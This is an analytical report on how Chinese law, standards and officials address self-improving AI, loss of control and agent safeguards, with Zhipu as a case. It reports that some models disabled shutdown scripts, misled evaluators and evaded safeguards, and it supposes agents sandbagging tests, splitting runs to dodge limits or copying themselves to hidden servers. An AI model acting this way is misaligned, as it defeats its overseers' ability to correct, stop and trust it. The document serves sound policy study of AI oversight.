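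A Hangzhou case suggests how hard it can be to prove fault. A chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. Disabling a hospital's computers is more serious than giving a wrong address, and a court might infer carelessness more readily, but the hospital would still have to prove fault.

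The opinion is stricter about AI in physical products such as self-driving cars. According to *Translating the Rules* (Sun, 2026), these fall under product liability, and judges should consider a system's capacity to learn and the user's control over it when deciding whether it was defective. A manufacturer can then be liable for a defect without having been careless. But China's Product Quality Law excuses manufacturers that have not put the product into circulation, so the stricter rule might not apply if the successor controlled a prototype robot that injured a visitor in the laboratory.

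The judges were trying not to deter developers. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told CCTV's *News 1+1* (2026) that the biggest argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold back technology. The head of the court's research office also wants criminal courts to be cautious in cases involving innovative conduct in AI research, according to People's Court Daily's *People-Centred AI for Good* (2026). The court's adjudication committee put more weight on users, and wanted the opinion to curb developers' urge for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety (*Technology Is No "Exemption Card"*, from the same newspaper). Liability may encourage the laboratory to keep better records, but a court acts only after someone has been harmed and brought a case.

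### The launch, and a model that keeps changing

Before October the laboratory must complete model filing for the successor. It is now a provider of this model, so the training data must comply with Article 7. Under Article 19, it must cooperate with inspections, explain its data, labelling rules and algorithms when officials ask, and give them technical help. Geopolitechs reports that companies must also submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, so if the laboratory skipped that review in January, officials might now find out.

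Officials could use these powers to ask how much of the research the agents did, but no rule requires them to. By then the successor has already done nine months of work, and refusing the filing would not undo its contribution to the next model.

Suppose the laboratory lets the launched model learn from its own work and installs an improved version every week. For changes to a filing, Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to the 2022 algorithm provisions, which require a provider to update its registration within ten working days if registered information changes, such as the service's name, field of use or type of algorithm. New weights need not change any of this information. The 2018 rule on security assessments requires a fresh assessment when new technology significantly changes a service's influence on public opinion or its ability to mobilise people. A model could therefore become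 much better at designing its successors without triggering either rule.

The laboratory is the first to decide whether its registered information is still correct, whether an upgrade is important enough to repeat the tests, and whether the ethical risk has changed enough for another review. CAC's local office can disagree and demand a new assessment, but only if it knows about the change. The ethics rules make weekly updates easier still, because two committee members can approve a minor change that does not worsen the balance of risks and benefits. Fifty such changes in a year might add up to a very different model, and the measures do not clearly require anyone to compare the first version with the last.

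### Can officials already see inside?

Chinese officials do not always need a specific article to ask a company for information, and a laboratory that needs CAC's approval for its next chatbot has good reason to answer. If an official asked in March to see the successor, the laboratory's director would probably not use Article 2 as grounds to refuse.

Some evidence supports this view. Inspectors already have a right to technical help with public services, and a company may well use the same engineers and computers for its public chatbot and its secret successor. Officials and company staff also know each other. DeepSeek and Alibaba employees helped to write the filing standard, and the Supreme People's Court consulted industry representatives on its opinion. The 2023 ethics measures also let anyone, including a worried engineer, formally report a violation to the authorities.

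But most of this evidence is about access, which is useful only if officials look for the right thing. An official who visits to discuss a labelling standard will not learn that agents now choose most of the experiments unless someone mentions it, and the staff may not know the exact share. CAC's visible enforcement has also focused on other things. Its 2026 campaign dealt with AI applications, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints about AI, but people cannot complain about a model they have never heard of.

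Officials could therefore probably get into a laboratory quickly after a warning or an accident, but it is much less likely that they routinely follow how its unreleased models are made. This judgement is tentative because Article 19 also requires inspectors to keep trade and state secrets confidential. The public might never find out if CAC had already questioned a laboratory about its self-improving agents.

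## What do Chinese leaders and official documents say about AI escaping control?

Chinese officials have warned since 2024 that AI might escape human control, and their warnings have grown stronger every year. In September 2026 TC260 wrote that AI already shows a trend towards recursive self-improvement, and in November the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning about human survival. None of these statements requires a laboratory to slow down. They are also hard to interpret, because Chinese officials use "control" to refer to political and social order as well as the behaviour of machines.

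### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. According to its introduction, the framework was meant to put into practice the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing's proposal for international cooperation on AI. TC260 could not rule out that AI might "independently acquire external resources, reproduce itself, generate self-awareness, and seek external power", and then compete with humans for control (translation from China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks*, 2024). The passage does not explain how a system would become capable of this.

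The second edition followed on 15 September 2025, during National Cybersecurity Awareness Week (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). Unlike the first, it described how the scenario might begin. AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A sudden leap is more worrying than slow progress because people would have less time to notice and react. But the leap could come from a training method that human researchers discovered rather than from AI improving itself, so this was not yet a warning about self-improvement.

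The 2025 edition also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on CAC's website said the principle should guard against risks to human survival, including a scenario of "AI breaking loose". Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important changes in the new edition.

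TC260 previously described self-improving AI as a future development, but its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes it as a present one. The preface states that AI has "already shown" (已显现出) a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models and algorithms optimise themselves and improve recursively (自我递归提升). It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed human foresight and control. A newspaper summary of Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) uses the weaker wording that AI "may show" such a trend, but the Chinese text is clear that TC260 thinks the trend has begun.

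It is less clear what TC260 thinks has begun. If the phrase includes AI that writes code for researchers, the claim is true of most leading laboratories. If it means AI that designs and trains its successor with little human input, the claim would be startling, and TC260 offers no evidence for it in the preface. TC260 also sets no threshold for moving from paying attention to taking action.

TC260's list of risks is more specific. Under model safety, it includes hallucination (false answers that sound plausible) and models that exceed their permissions, get around safeguards or mislead their evaluators. TC260 cites industry reports that a few models have already behaved in such ways, and warns that these models may be harder to interrupt and their test results harder to trust. Another entry covers agents that start a cyber attack on their own initiative while carrying out a legitimate task.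 TC260 puts AI's escape from human control in a separate group, with AI's effects on social structures, culture and ethics.

In the 2024 edition, TC260 attributed the danger to self-awareness and a search for power, but these entries attribute it to models that break rules to complete a task, which requires no self-awareness. Many AI safety researchers explain the danger in the same way. For example, an agent told to raise a test score may find that cheating works. The new explanation probably makes regulation easier, because inspectors can test whether a model stays within its permissions but have no accepted test for self-awareness.

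### What the leaders have said

Premier Li Qiang, who heads the State Council, warned in June 2026 that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*. That page is a machine-written summary of news reports, so Li's exact words are uncertain. He was speaking to an international audience at the World Economic Forum's Summer Davos in Dalian, and he used the danger mainly to argue for faster global governance. He also mentioned job disruption, security threats and ethical lapses.

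Xi Jinping's statements matter most because officials and drafters throughout the system copy his wording. In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch both the risks inherent in AI and those that follow from its use. He also compared AI to a thousand-li horse, a legendary horse that can run about 500 kilometres in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Xinhua extended the comparison in a commentary the next day, warning that a horse without reins might turn wild and escape its human riders.

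Xi asked four questions in the speech, beginning with how people should live with machines that start to think. The passages that Xinhua and The Straits Times quote do not mention self-improvement, but they influenced later documents. Framework 3.0 opens with a sentence from the speech, and its drafters present it as part of the search for answers to Xi's four questions. Its principle on loss of control ends with his demand that AI always remain under human control.

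This borrowing lets readers separate the obligatory language from what the drafters added. The drafters seem to have added the sentence on recursive self-improvement, so it is better evidence of what TC260's experts think than of what Xi thinks. But CAC guided the work and is unlikely to have let the committee publish a claim that contradicted Xi's position.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin, who is also his ministry's Party secretary, went into more detail in an article of 13 September 2026. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026) reports that he published it through China Cyberspace, CAC's outlet. Chen named six principal risks, including one to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). He also wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber,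 could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

A hostile government could use those models against China while keeping them fully under its own control. Chen therefore worries mostly about who controls a powerful system, and much less about the system escaping control, as one would expect from the head of an intelligence service. Halter concludes that the Party worries most about how AI will affect its hold on the political process. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, similarly argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

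Both readings fit Chen's article better than they fit Framework 3.0. Chen is a security minister and the framework comes from a standards committee, which has a different job, so neither text gives the whole official view. Self-improvement looks like a minor concern in Chen's article and a more important one in the framework's preface, but the framework's drafters have much less power than Chen.

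### The warning in Qiushi

The strongest language appears in Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. The journal gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name.

Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show "continuous self-evolution" (持续自我进化), and that traditional assessments can hardly predict the limits of their abilities. Regulators therefore have to oversee systems whose abilities keep changing, as did the ethics committee of the imaginary Shanghai laboratory.

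The passage that attracted attention ends a paragraph on cross-border risks. Qing Yuan first discusses faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan finds it more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

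Most of the essay is about diplomacy. Qing Yuan complains that international talks take years, that too many forums work side by side, and that certain countries use export controls and exclusive clubs to hold others back. The recommendations include sharing tools that detect risks, leaving industry room to experiment, and setting red lines, though Qing Yuan does not say where these lines should be. Qing Yuan also advises countries to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, so a government that followed this advice would probably address self-improving AI last.

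### How much the language shows

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan calls the essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and that Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown.

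These readings are compatible, because Sheehan was commenting on what a Party journal's editors are now willing to print, and they can print a stronger warning without any ministry changing its plans. The essay appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have had foreign readers in mind.

The translation is also uncertain. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean an "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs. A burst could be any period of rapid progress, while an intelligence explosion usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster. The looser translation would weaken the link to recursive self-improvement, but it wouldn't change Qing Yuan's remark about agents that evolve continuously or the warning about human survival.

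On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the essay under one of its own columns, with the sentence on survival unchanged. This version left out the recommendations and linked to the full text. The republication makes it less likely that the editors had simply overlooked the warning, though it doesn't show that anyone in the top leadership asked for it.

However, an earlier report on AI safety gave loss of control a "medium-low priority". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, published it in November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the report ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated the possible harm from loss of control as very severe, but thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain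 industries ranked higher because they were likely, even though they would do less damage.

This ranking is evidence of what technical advisers close to MIIT thought a year ago, and it may already be out of date. CAICT grouped loss of control with AI that becomes self-aware, which makes the danger look more remote than if an agent only had to break a rule to finish its task. If CAICT accepted TC260's statement that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, its method would require it to raise its estimates of likelihood and maturity, and therefore the priority. Even in 2025, CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

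CAICT's own testing covered a more immediate danger. It assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for faulty code and for their usefulness to attackers, and rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. The report also found that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. The filing test for chatbots also focuses on compliance.

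Strong warnings have nevertheless moved closer to the centre of power. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which CAC organises, warned that advanced AI could endanger "even human survival" and discussed loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. The official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, and AI Safety in China concluded that experts, rather than political leaders, were driving this discussion. A year later, a similar warning appeared in a Party journal, which Chinese experts can now cite when they ask for money or rules. Making that case would have been harder in 2025.

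Most Chinese policymakers still seem to see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Framework 3.0 supports this view. In it, TC260 asks for research into shared rules on "catastrophic risks", but in the same paragraph calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). This suggests that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it, but have not decided to give up any progress in AI to prevent it.

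### What officials mean by control

AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct or stop a system, no matter who those people work for. Chinese officials use the term more broadly, and Chinese scholars have not agreed on what it covers.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature. The glossary starts from the ordinary meaning of control, which is keeping something within its proper range, and distinguishes two ways of losing it. A system may stop working according to set rules or human wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. Under the first, a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn is briefly out of control even if its owner can switch it off at once, though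 safety researchers would normally call that a malfunction.

Official documents use "loss of control" even more broadly. In the 2025 framework, TC260 wrote of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to Sheehan and Singer. The fear was that terrorists might obtain this knowledge through AI, which could happen even if the AI did exactly what its user asked. In the 2026 edition, TC260 also counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software among AI's inherent safety risks. AI safety researchers would not call that a failure to control AI, but the classification is less odd in Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

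The difference is even greater when political order is involved. If a chatbot helps a user write a leaflet for a banned protest, safety researchers would still consider it under control, because it followed its instructions and its developer can shut it down. CAC would consider that the provider had failed to control it. A model that never produces a forbidden sentence but deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities would alarm safety researchers, but an official who checks only its political answers would find nothing wrong. TC260's entry on models that mislead evaluators shows that some Chinese experts also see this danger.

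The two meanings overlap when an AI system escapes everyone's control, including the Party's. Preventing this is therefore in the leadership's own interest, whatever it thinks of Western arguments that AI could cause human extinction.

The two concepts of loss of control differ again if self-improvement works as its developers hope. If the Shanghai laboratory's agents built a series of ever stronger models that all obeyed the laboratory's founder, safety researchers might worry about so much power in one person's hands, but they would not usually call this loss of control. The Party very probably would, because an organisation outside its command would have abilities that the state lacked. Under the broader concept, Beijing therefore has a reason to intervene even when the technology works as intended.

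It could also make officials feel safe too early. The Party can control a laboratory through its managers, its Party committee and its need for official approvals, but these all help officials give orders to people. Even a founder who wanted to obey an order to stop the agents could not do so if they had already copied themselves to servers the laboratory did not know about.

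## What safeguards do the safety framework and the agent guidelines ask for?

Framework 3.0 and the agent guidelines of May 2026 call for many of the safeguards that a self-improving system would need, such as limits on an agent's permissions and ways to interrupt it and undo its work. But neither text is binding, and both leave companies to apply most of the safeguards themselves. They also grade risk largely by where people use an AI system, so the risk of an agent that works only inside a laboratory is hard to grade.

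### What Framework 3.0 expects of developers

TC260 released the framework on 14 September 2026. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), the launch notice from CAC's news account, names a cyberspace research institute and CAC's own data and technology centre as two of the bodies that helped write the framework. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs argues that CAC keeps its influence over AI policy partly through yearly updates to the framework.

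The framework has five principles:

1. Officials should tolerate experiments but act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival.
2. Safeguards should match the grade of risk, and officials should keep adjusting them as the technology changes.
3. Technical measures and management should work together, with separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users.
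4. China should cooperate with other countries on rules and standards.
5. People should be able to trust AI and must not lose control of it, which requires laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response.

The second principle has the most practical consequences. TC260 grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The grading principles first appeared in the 2025 edition, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European standards office. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that the level of safety measures should depend on the risks developers find as they innovate, rather than on a fixed balance between safety and innovation. That suits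 self-improving AI quite well, because the safeguards would become stricter as the system became more capable, provided someone noticed the change.

The framework also covers research, which the Interim Measures on generative AI exempt. Companies should build safety into every stage from design and development to launch, operation and retirement, according to CCTV's *Key Points of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Li Yangchun, an official at the research institute that helped write the framework, described three layers of checks to CCTV, in which the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators carry out spot checks. If laboratories applied all three to their unreleased models, outsiders would see those models much earlier than they do today.

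The guidance for developing models and algorithms takes up about two pages of the 48-page Chinese text, roughly half as much as the guidance for users. TC260's first edition had already asked developers to secure the training environment and test their models regularly. Wang Zhiwei, who works at CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The lack of tests for contaminated data matters most for self-improving AI, because TC260 warns that synthetic data can accumulate and amplify errors, and agents that train their successors would probably produce a lot of it.

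TC260 also wants regulators to use regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a company can test something new without the usual penalties for mistakes. Officials could learn what to regulate by watching a laboratory in a sandbox hand over more and more of its research to agents. However, tolerating mistakes is safe only if people can correct them afterwards, which they could not do if an agent had already copied itself elsewhere. One existing sandbox, at a training-data centre in Beijing, instead helps medical and aerospace data to circulate, according to Xinhua.

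The longest of the framework's three appendices, at nine pages, covers managing agent risk. In the main text, TC260 sorts agent risks into four types: misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. All four could affect a research agent, but they are ways for an agent to fail at its task or exceed its authority. An agent that built a stronger model as instructed would do neither.

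### The agent guidelines of May 2026

CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued the agent guidelines together on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation. Ten of the 38 points are about safety and governance, and 19 describe uses the government wants to encourage, from farming to courts.

The three agencies want better tools for detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They present this as a research goal, so a company without such tools breaks no rule. Recovery is harder for a self-improving system than for an office assistant. A company can restore a backup if an assistant deletes a folder, but if a flawed agent has produced training data for three generations of models, the laboratory would have to find everything each model learned from that data and might have to retrain them all.

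Developers should also sort an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those that the agent may make alone. The user must know what the agent does on its own and have the final say over it. With a shopping assistant, this protects the customer. But the user of the imaginary Shanghai laboratory's research agents is the laboratory itself, so the rule protects the company's control over its agents without increasing the public's control over the company. Even the laboratory's final say has little effect if nobody has time to check what the agents did overnight.

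How strictly regulators treat agents depends on the sector. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", CAC and the relevant regulators decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and recalls under existing laws and standards. The agencies also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. In lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, they rely on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

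Companies have started on the last of these. In November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and CAICT, launched a self-discipline pact on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to Science and Technology Daily. The pact covers trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them, which matters much less for agents that run only on one laboratory's computers than for those that deal with other companies' agents. The guidelines also propose voluntary credit ratings, under which a company could lose standing for hiding defects.

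The agent guidelines list AI research among the uses to encourage, not among the sectors marked for mandatory standards. The agencies want software agents that can handle requirements, architecture, code and testing, and scientific agents that can design experiments, run them and analyse the results. A company that combined the two and applied them to machine learning would have most of what it needs for AI that improves AI. The guidelines are probably meant for ordinary software and laboratory science, but nothing in them excludes this use.

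Beijing's city government goes further. In October 2026, four of its departments issued ten measures on agents, in which they promise to "explore" graded supervision. Xinhua reported that Lin Jianhua, a deputy head of the city's development and reform commission, said Beijing hoped to support models that learn online and evolve autonomously. Lin was talking about raising the limits of machine intelligence and did not present self-evolution as a danger.

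Many Chinese experts are also less worried than American ones about agents escaping control. According to Geopolitechs, they argue that such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can impose computing quotas, spending limits, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. This argument is good for an agent that books flights but weaker for a research agent, which needs a lot of computing power to do its job and may have to edit the software that enforces the limits. Four months after the guidelines, TC260 cited reports that some models had altered or disabled shutdown scripts to finish their tasks.

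### The more detailed standards

Neither document specifies exactly what engineers should build. TC260 has started to fill this gap with a 90-page report on agents, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards. Xinhua's online arm and CAICT, with other organisations, have moved faster. On 10 June 2026 they published a guide to the security of assistant agents that sets out five levels, L1 to L5.

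These levels measure how well an agent is protected, not how dangerous it is. An L1 assistant has basic protection, while an L5 assistant should withstand persistent, sophisticated attacks and leave records that auditors can trace. Xinhua describes requirements for each step of an agent's work. The agent should have only the permissions it needs, call outside tools through a controlled gateway, and work in an isolated environment. A person should review high-risk operations. When several agents work together, they should verify each other's identity, and the operator should monitor how they behave as a group.

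The guide is meant for assistants in offices, government, finance and healthcare, though nearly all of these safeguards would also be useful in a laboratory. In finance, for example, a person must review every operation that moves money, but the guide has no equivalent rule for operations that change a model. It also recommends that assistants draw on authoritative sources of knowledge, which Xinhua supplies.

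MIIT has backed a safety benchmark, published in July 2026, but someone still has to decide which scores are too dangerous.

TC260's emergency response guide, published on 22 September 2025 and summarised by AI Safety in China, applies only after something has gone wrong, such as a data leak. It would not help the Shanghai laboratory with an agent that got slightly better at designing models every week, because there would be no incident to classify on any single day.

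### Grading an agent that runs experiments

On 15 July 2026, TC260 published a draft national standard that sets out a procedure for grading AI applications. According to China Briefing, a business publication, the developer or operator first classifies the application by its setting, its task and its level of intelligence and autonomy. The assessor then estimates how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, and assigns one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The strictest result determines the overall level.

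Suppose the Shanghai laboratory gives an agent 500 chips and asks it to find a more efficient way to train the company's next model. The agent writes code, launches training runs and recommends the best method. It can read the company's model weights and access the internet.

The agent does research inside one company and has high autonomy. Its task is harder to classify, because the draft distinguishes content generation, decision support and autonomous control, and the agent does some of each. A cautious assessor might grade it as follows on the five areas of risk in the draft's appendix.

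| Area of risk | What could go wrong | Plausible level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | The agent breaks out of its test environment or leaks the weights | Major |
| Information | It reports false results to the research team | General |
| Physical world | Very little, unless it controls equipment | Low |
| Cognition and derivative risks | It trains a successor with aims that nobody intended | Anything from general to extraordinarily major |
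| Ethics | Nobody can establish who is responsible for a harmful result | General |

The overall level would be at least "major", the second highest, because of the risk to cyber systems. The fourth row could raise it further, but only if the assessor thought that outcome reasonably likely. An assessor who shared CAICT's 2025 view that loss of control was unlikely in the near term might give that row a middling grade, while one who took TC260's warning about self-acceleration seriously might give it the top grade. Following the procedure would not settle this disagreement, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

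Framework 3.0 could also produce a lower grade than the draft standard, because scale of use is one of its criteria. An agent with ten users in one building ranks very low if scale means the number of users, but may rank high if it means computing power or the number of copies. The second reading makes far more sense for a self-improving system, whose effects depend on what it builds and hardly at all on how many people use it.

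A "major" grade would not automatically bring any particular safeguards. China Briefing describes the draft as a common method to which regulators could later attach requirements for each sector. In July TC260 invited organisations to help write such documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, but not for AI research. The laboratory would therefore have to choose its own safeguards from the other texts. A sensible set might look like this:

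- The agent can read the training code but cannot change the software that limits its chips or records its actions.
- It works on an isolated network, without the internet access it had at first.
- A researcher approves every training run above a certain size, and every change that will go into the next model.
- The laboratory keeps earlier versions of the model, with a record of which data each agent produced.
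- Staff can stop all the agents at once through a system that the agents cannot reach.

These measures would slow the laboratory somewhat, and its managers could drop any of them without breaking a rule in the framework or the guidelines. The managers would also have to decide what counts as a "high-risk operation". An agent could stay below even a cautious-sounding limit, such as 100 chips for a day, by splitting a large experiment into many small runs.

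The draft may not apply, because it covers AI applications and the laboratory could call the agent a research tool. If it does apply, the laboratory does its own grading and should repeat it as the agent changes. Of the draft's features, repeated grading best suits self-improvement, but it would be more reliable with a fixed trigger, such as a new grade whenever the agent starts running on a stronger model.

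### Thresholds, reports and orders to stop

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra duties begin. For example, a regulator might require an outside review once an agent can do a week of research without help. Neither the principles of Framework 3.0 nor the agent guidelines contain such a threshold, and the officials and scholars who explained the framework on television did not mention one. The framework's "level of intelligence" comes closest, but it is only one of several factors in a system's grade, so a very capable system in a harmless-looking setting might still receive a low grade.

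The texts do not create a firm duty to report either. The guidelines mention reporting for lower-risk agents but do not specify what companies should report or how often. The emergency guide and CAC's binding rules on cybersecurity incidents apply only after an incident has occurred. The Shanghai laboratory could therefore hand half of its research to agents, and these texts would not require it to tell anyone.

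Neither the framework nor the guidelines could give officials the power to halt a training run, because neither has legal force of its own. The closest measure is a recall, but recalls remove products already in use. The red lines that CCTV's interviewer singled out in Framework 3.0 concern downloading and using open-source models, which happens after training.

Companies still have reasons to follow these texts. Wen calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. China Briefing says state-owned enterprises may require compliance with the grading standard in their tenders before any law does. Both pressures work best on products. For example, a bank buying a customer-service agent can ask for the agent's grade, but no customer will ask about the other agents that helped train it.

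### How a voluntary text became binding

Labels on AI-generated content are the clearest case of a recommendation becoming compulsory. TC260's first framework only recommended standards on visible and hidden labels. Less than a year later, the labelling rules of September 2025 required both. The labelling standard is the only mandatory one among four generative AI standards from 2025, according to *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), an overview by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions.

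A rule on self-improvement would probably take longer to write than a labeling rule, even if the leadership wanted one. Inspectors can check for a label in seconds, but they have no comparable way to check how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI.

Regulation of agents on phones may be following the same path. On 6 November 2026, six months after the guidelines, MIIT published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. China already requires phones to pass tests before they can connect to its networks, and MIIT is now adding risk assessments and requirements on permissions, data security and how agents carry out tasks. People's Daily Online's *Agents Pre-Installed on Phones Will Need a Licence to Work* (2026) describes agents that answer messages, order food and book flights. The notice covers several of the same subjects as the guidelines, which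 MIIT co-signed, but Xinhua's report does not mention a connection, so the link is an inference.

The notice is stricter about upgrades than any rule for a laboratory's internal models. A company upgrading a phone's agent over the internet must write a plan, have experts assess it and ask for comments before releasing the new version to users. If MIIT applied the same procedure to research agents, experts would examine each stronger agent before it started work on its successor. But MIIT can enforce the rule on phones because manufacturers need its approval to connect them to the network, whereas a laboratory can run a new agent on its own computers without such approval.

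## What are Chinese laboratories doing about self-improvement and its dangers?

At least one leading Chinese laboratory is openly trying to build AI that trains its own successor. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has told investors that its next model will learn in environments that the current one builds. So far, it has demonstrated only an agent that helped make its servers about three times faster, while engineers reviewed the risky changes. Chinese companies have done more safety work since 2024, but this work rests on promises that nobody can enforce. Outsiders also know little about models that companies keep internal.

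### Zhipu's "fully self-training" model

In September 2026 Zhipu announced that it would raise about HK$39.3 billion (US$5 billion) from new shares and convertible bonds. According to Wallstreetcn's *Zhipu Gives an Early Look at GLM-6.0*, about 60% of the money is for the next GLM model, a method Zhipu calls "fully self-training" (完全自训练), and computing infrastructure. iFeng's *Tang Jie: Zhipu Has Achieved the Smallest RSI Loop* (2026) overstates the spending on recursive self-improvement (RSI) by counting the whole 60%, because any large new model would need many of the same chips.

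Zhipu's stock exchange filing describes a loop with three parts:

- Models produce training data, partly by playing against each other. Software checks the results against rules or by running the code, other models review them, and people inspect samples.
- Agents turn real-world tasks into training exercises. They attempt each task, write the program that will mark the answers, and check that the task is solvable.
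- Models help to rewrite the software that trains and runs them.

"Fully" is an exaggeration even as a description of the plan, since people still inspect samples of the data. None of the three parts lets a model choose its successor's architecture or aims. The plan would still take Zhipu well beyond AI that writes code for researchers, because the old model would determine much of what the new one trains on and how its work is scored.

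This could let mistakes through. If GLM wrongly classes a way of storing passwords as safe, it may set an exercise on it, write a marking program that accepts it and approve the result as a reviewer. The three checks would look independent but repeat the same mistake. Running the code would not help either, because insecure code often runs without errors.

Zhipu expects to spend all the money by the end of June 2028, so this is a plan for its next models. Its co-founder Tang Jie had already told investors in August that GLM-6.0 would aim at self-evolution. According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), Tang considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work), but thinks it creates new risks for human oversight.

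### What its agent has done so far

Zhipu's first published result concerns only the third part of the loop. The company wanted to run GLM-5.3-Flash on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, which have less mature software and poorer documentation than Nvidia's. The system went from its first run to handling all customer traffic in two weeks, and its throughput (the work done in a given time) rose 3.2 times, according to Wallstreetcn's *Zhipu Publishes Its First RSI Result*. Infrastructure engineers shared the work with an agent that ran on GLM-5.3.

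The agent tended to get stuck because it did not know why something had got worse, and rarely because it couldn't write code. A 20% fall in throughput, for example, shows that there is a fault, but not where it is or what to test next, and a full test of the system takes hours. The engineers therefore gave the agent quick tools to answer narrower questions, such as whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going, and which of two options was faster under given conditions.

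The agent used these tools to trace a rounding error that grew as texts got longer. It also found that one kind of data transfer was holding up other work, and fixing this cut the overhead from over 30% to under 1%. Finally, it rewrote a routine that repeated the same calculation four times, and the new version ran 1.71 times as fast.

These are real engineering results, but the figures are Zhipu's own. The 3.2 figure compares the finished system with its first version, so it doesn't show how much the same engineers would have achieved without the agent. The finished system came close to the efficiency of ordinary Nvidia systems, which suggests that much of the gain was catching up and that a second round would probably gain less.

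Faster servers matter for self-training because models produce training data by attempting tasks, and Zhipu could now run about three times as many attempts on the same chips. That would not make the next model three times better, and Zhipu has not yet shown that a model trained this way beats one trained with more human help.

Tang made a similarly limited claim, writing that "We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists." People still set the goals, build the feedback tools and review every high-risk change. The AI runs experiments under supervision, but that supervision depends on what Zhipu considers high-risk. Correcting a rounding error, for example, looks harmless but changes what a model computes. Zhipu's correction has also gone into Flash Linear Attention, an open-source library, so an agent's work inside one company can reach other developers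 without the company releasing a model.

### What the other developers say

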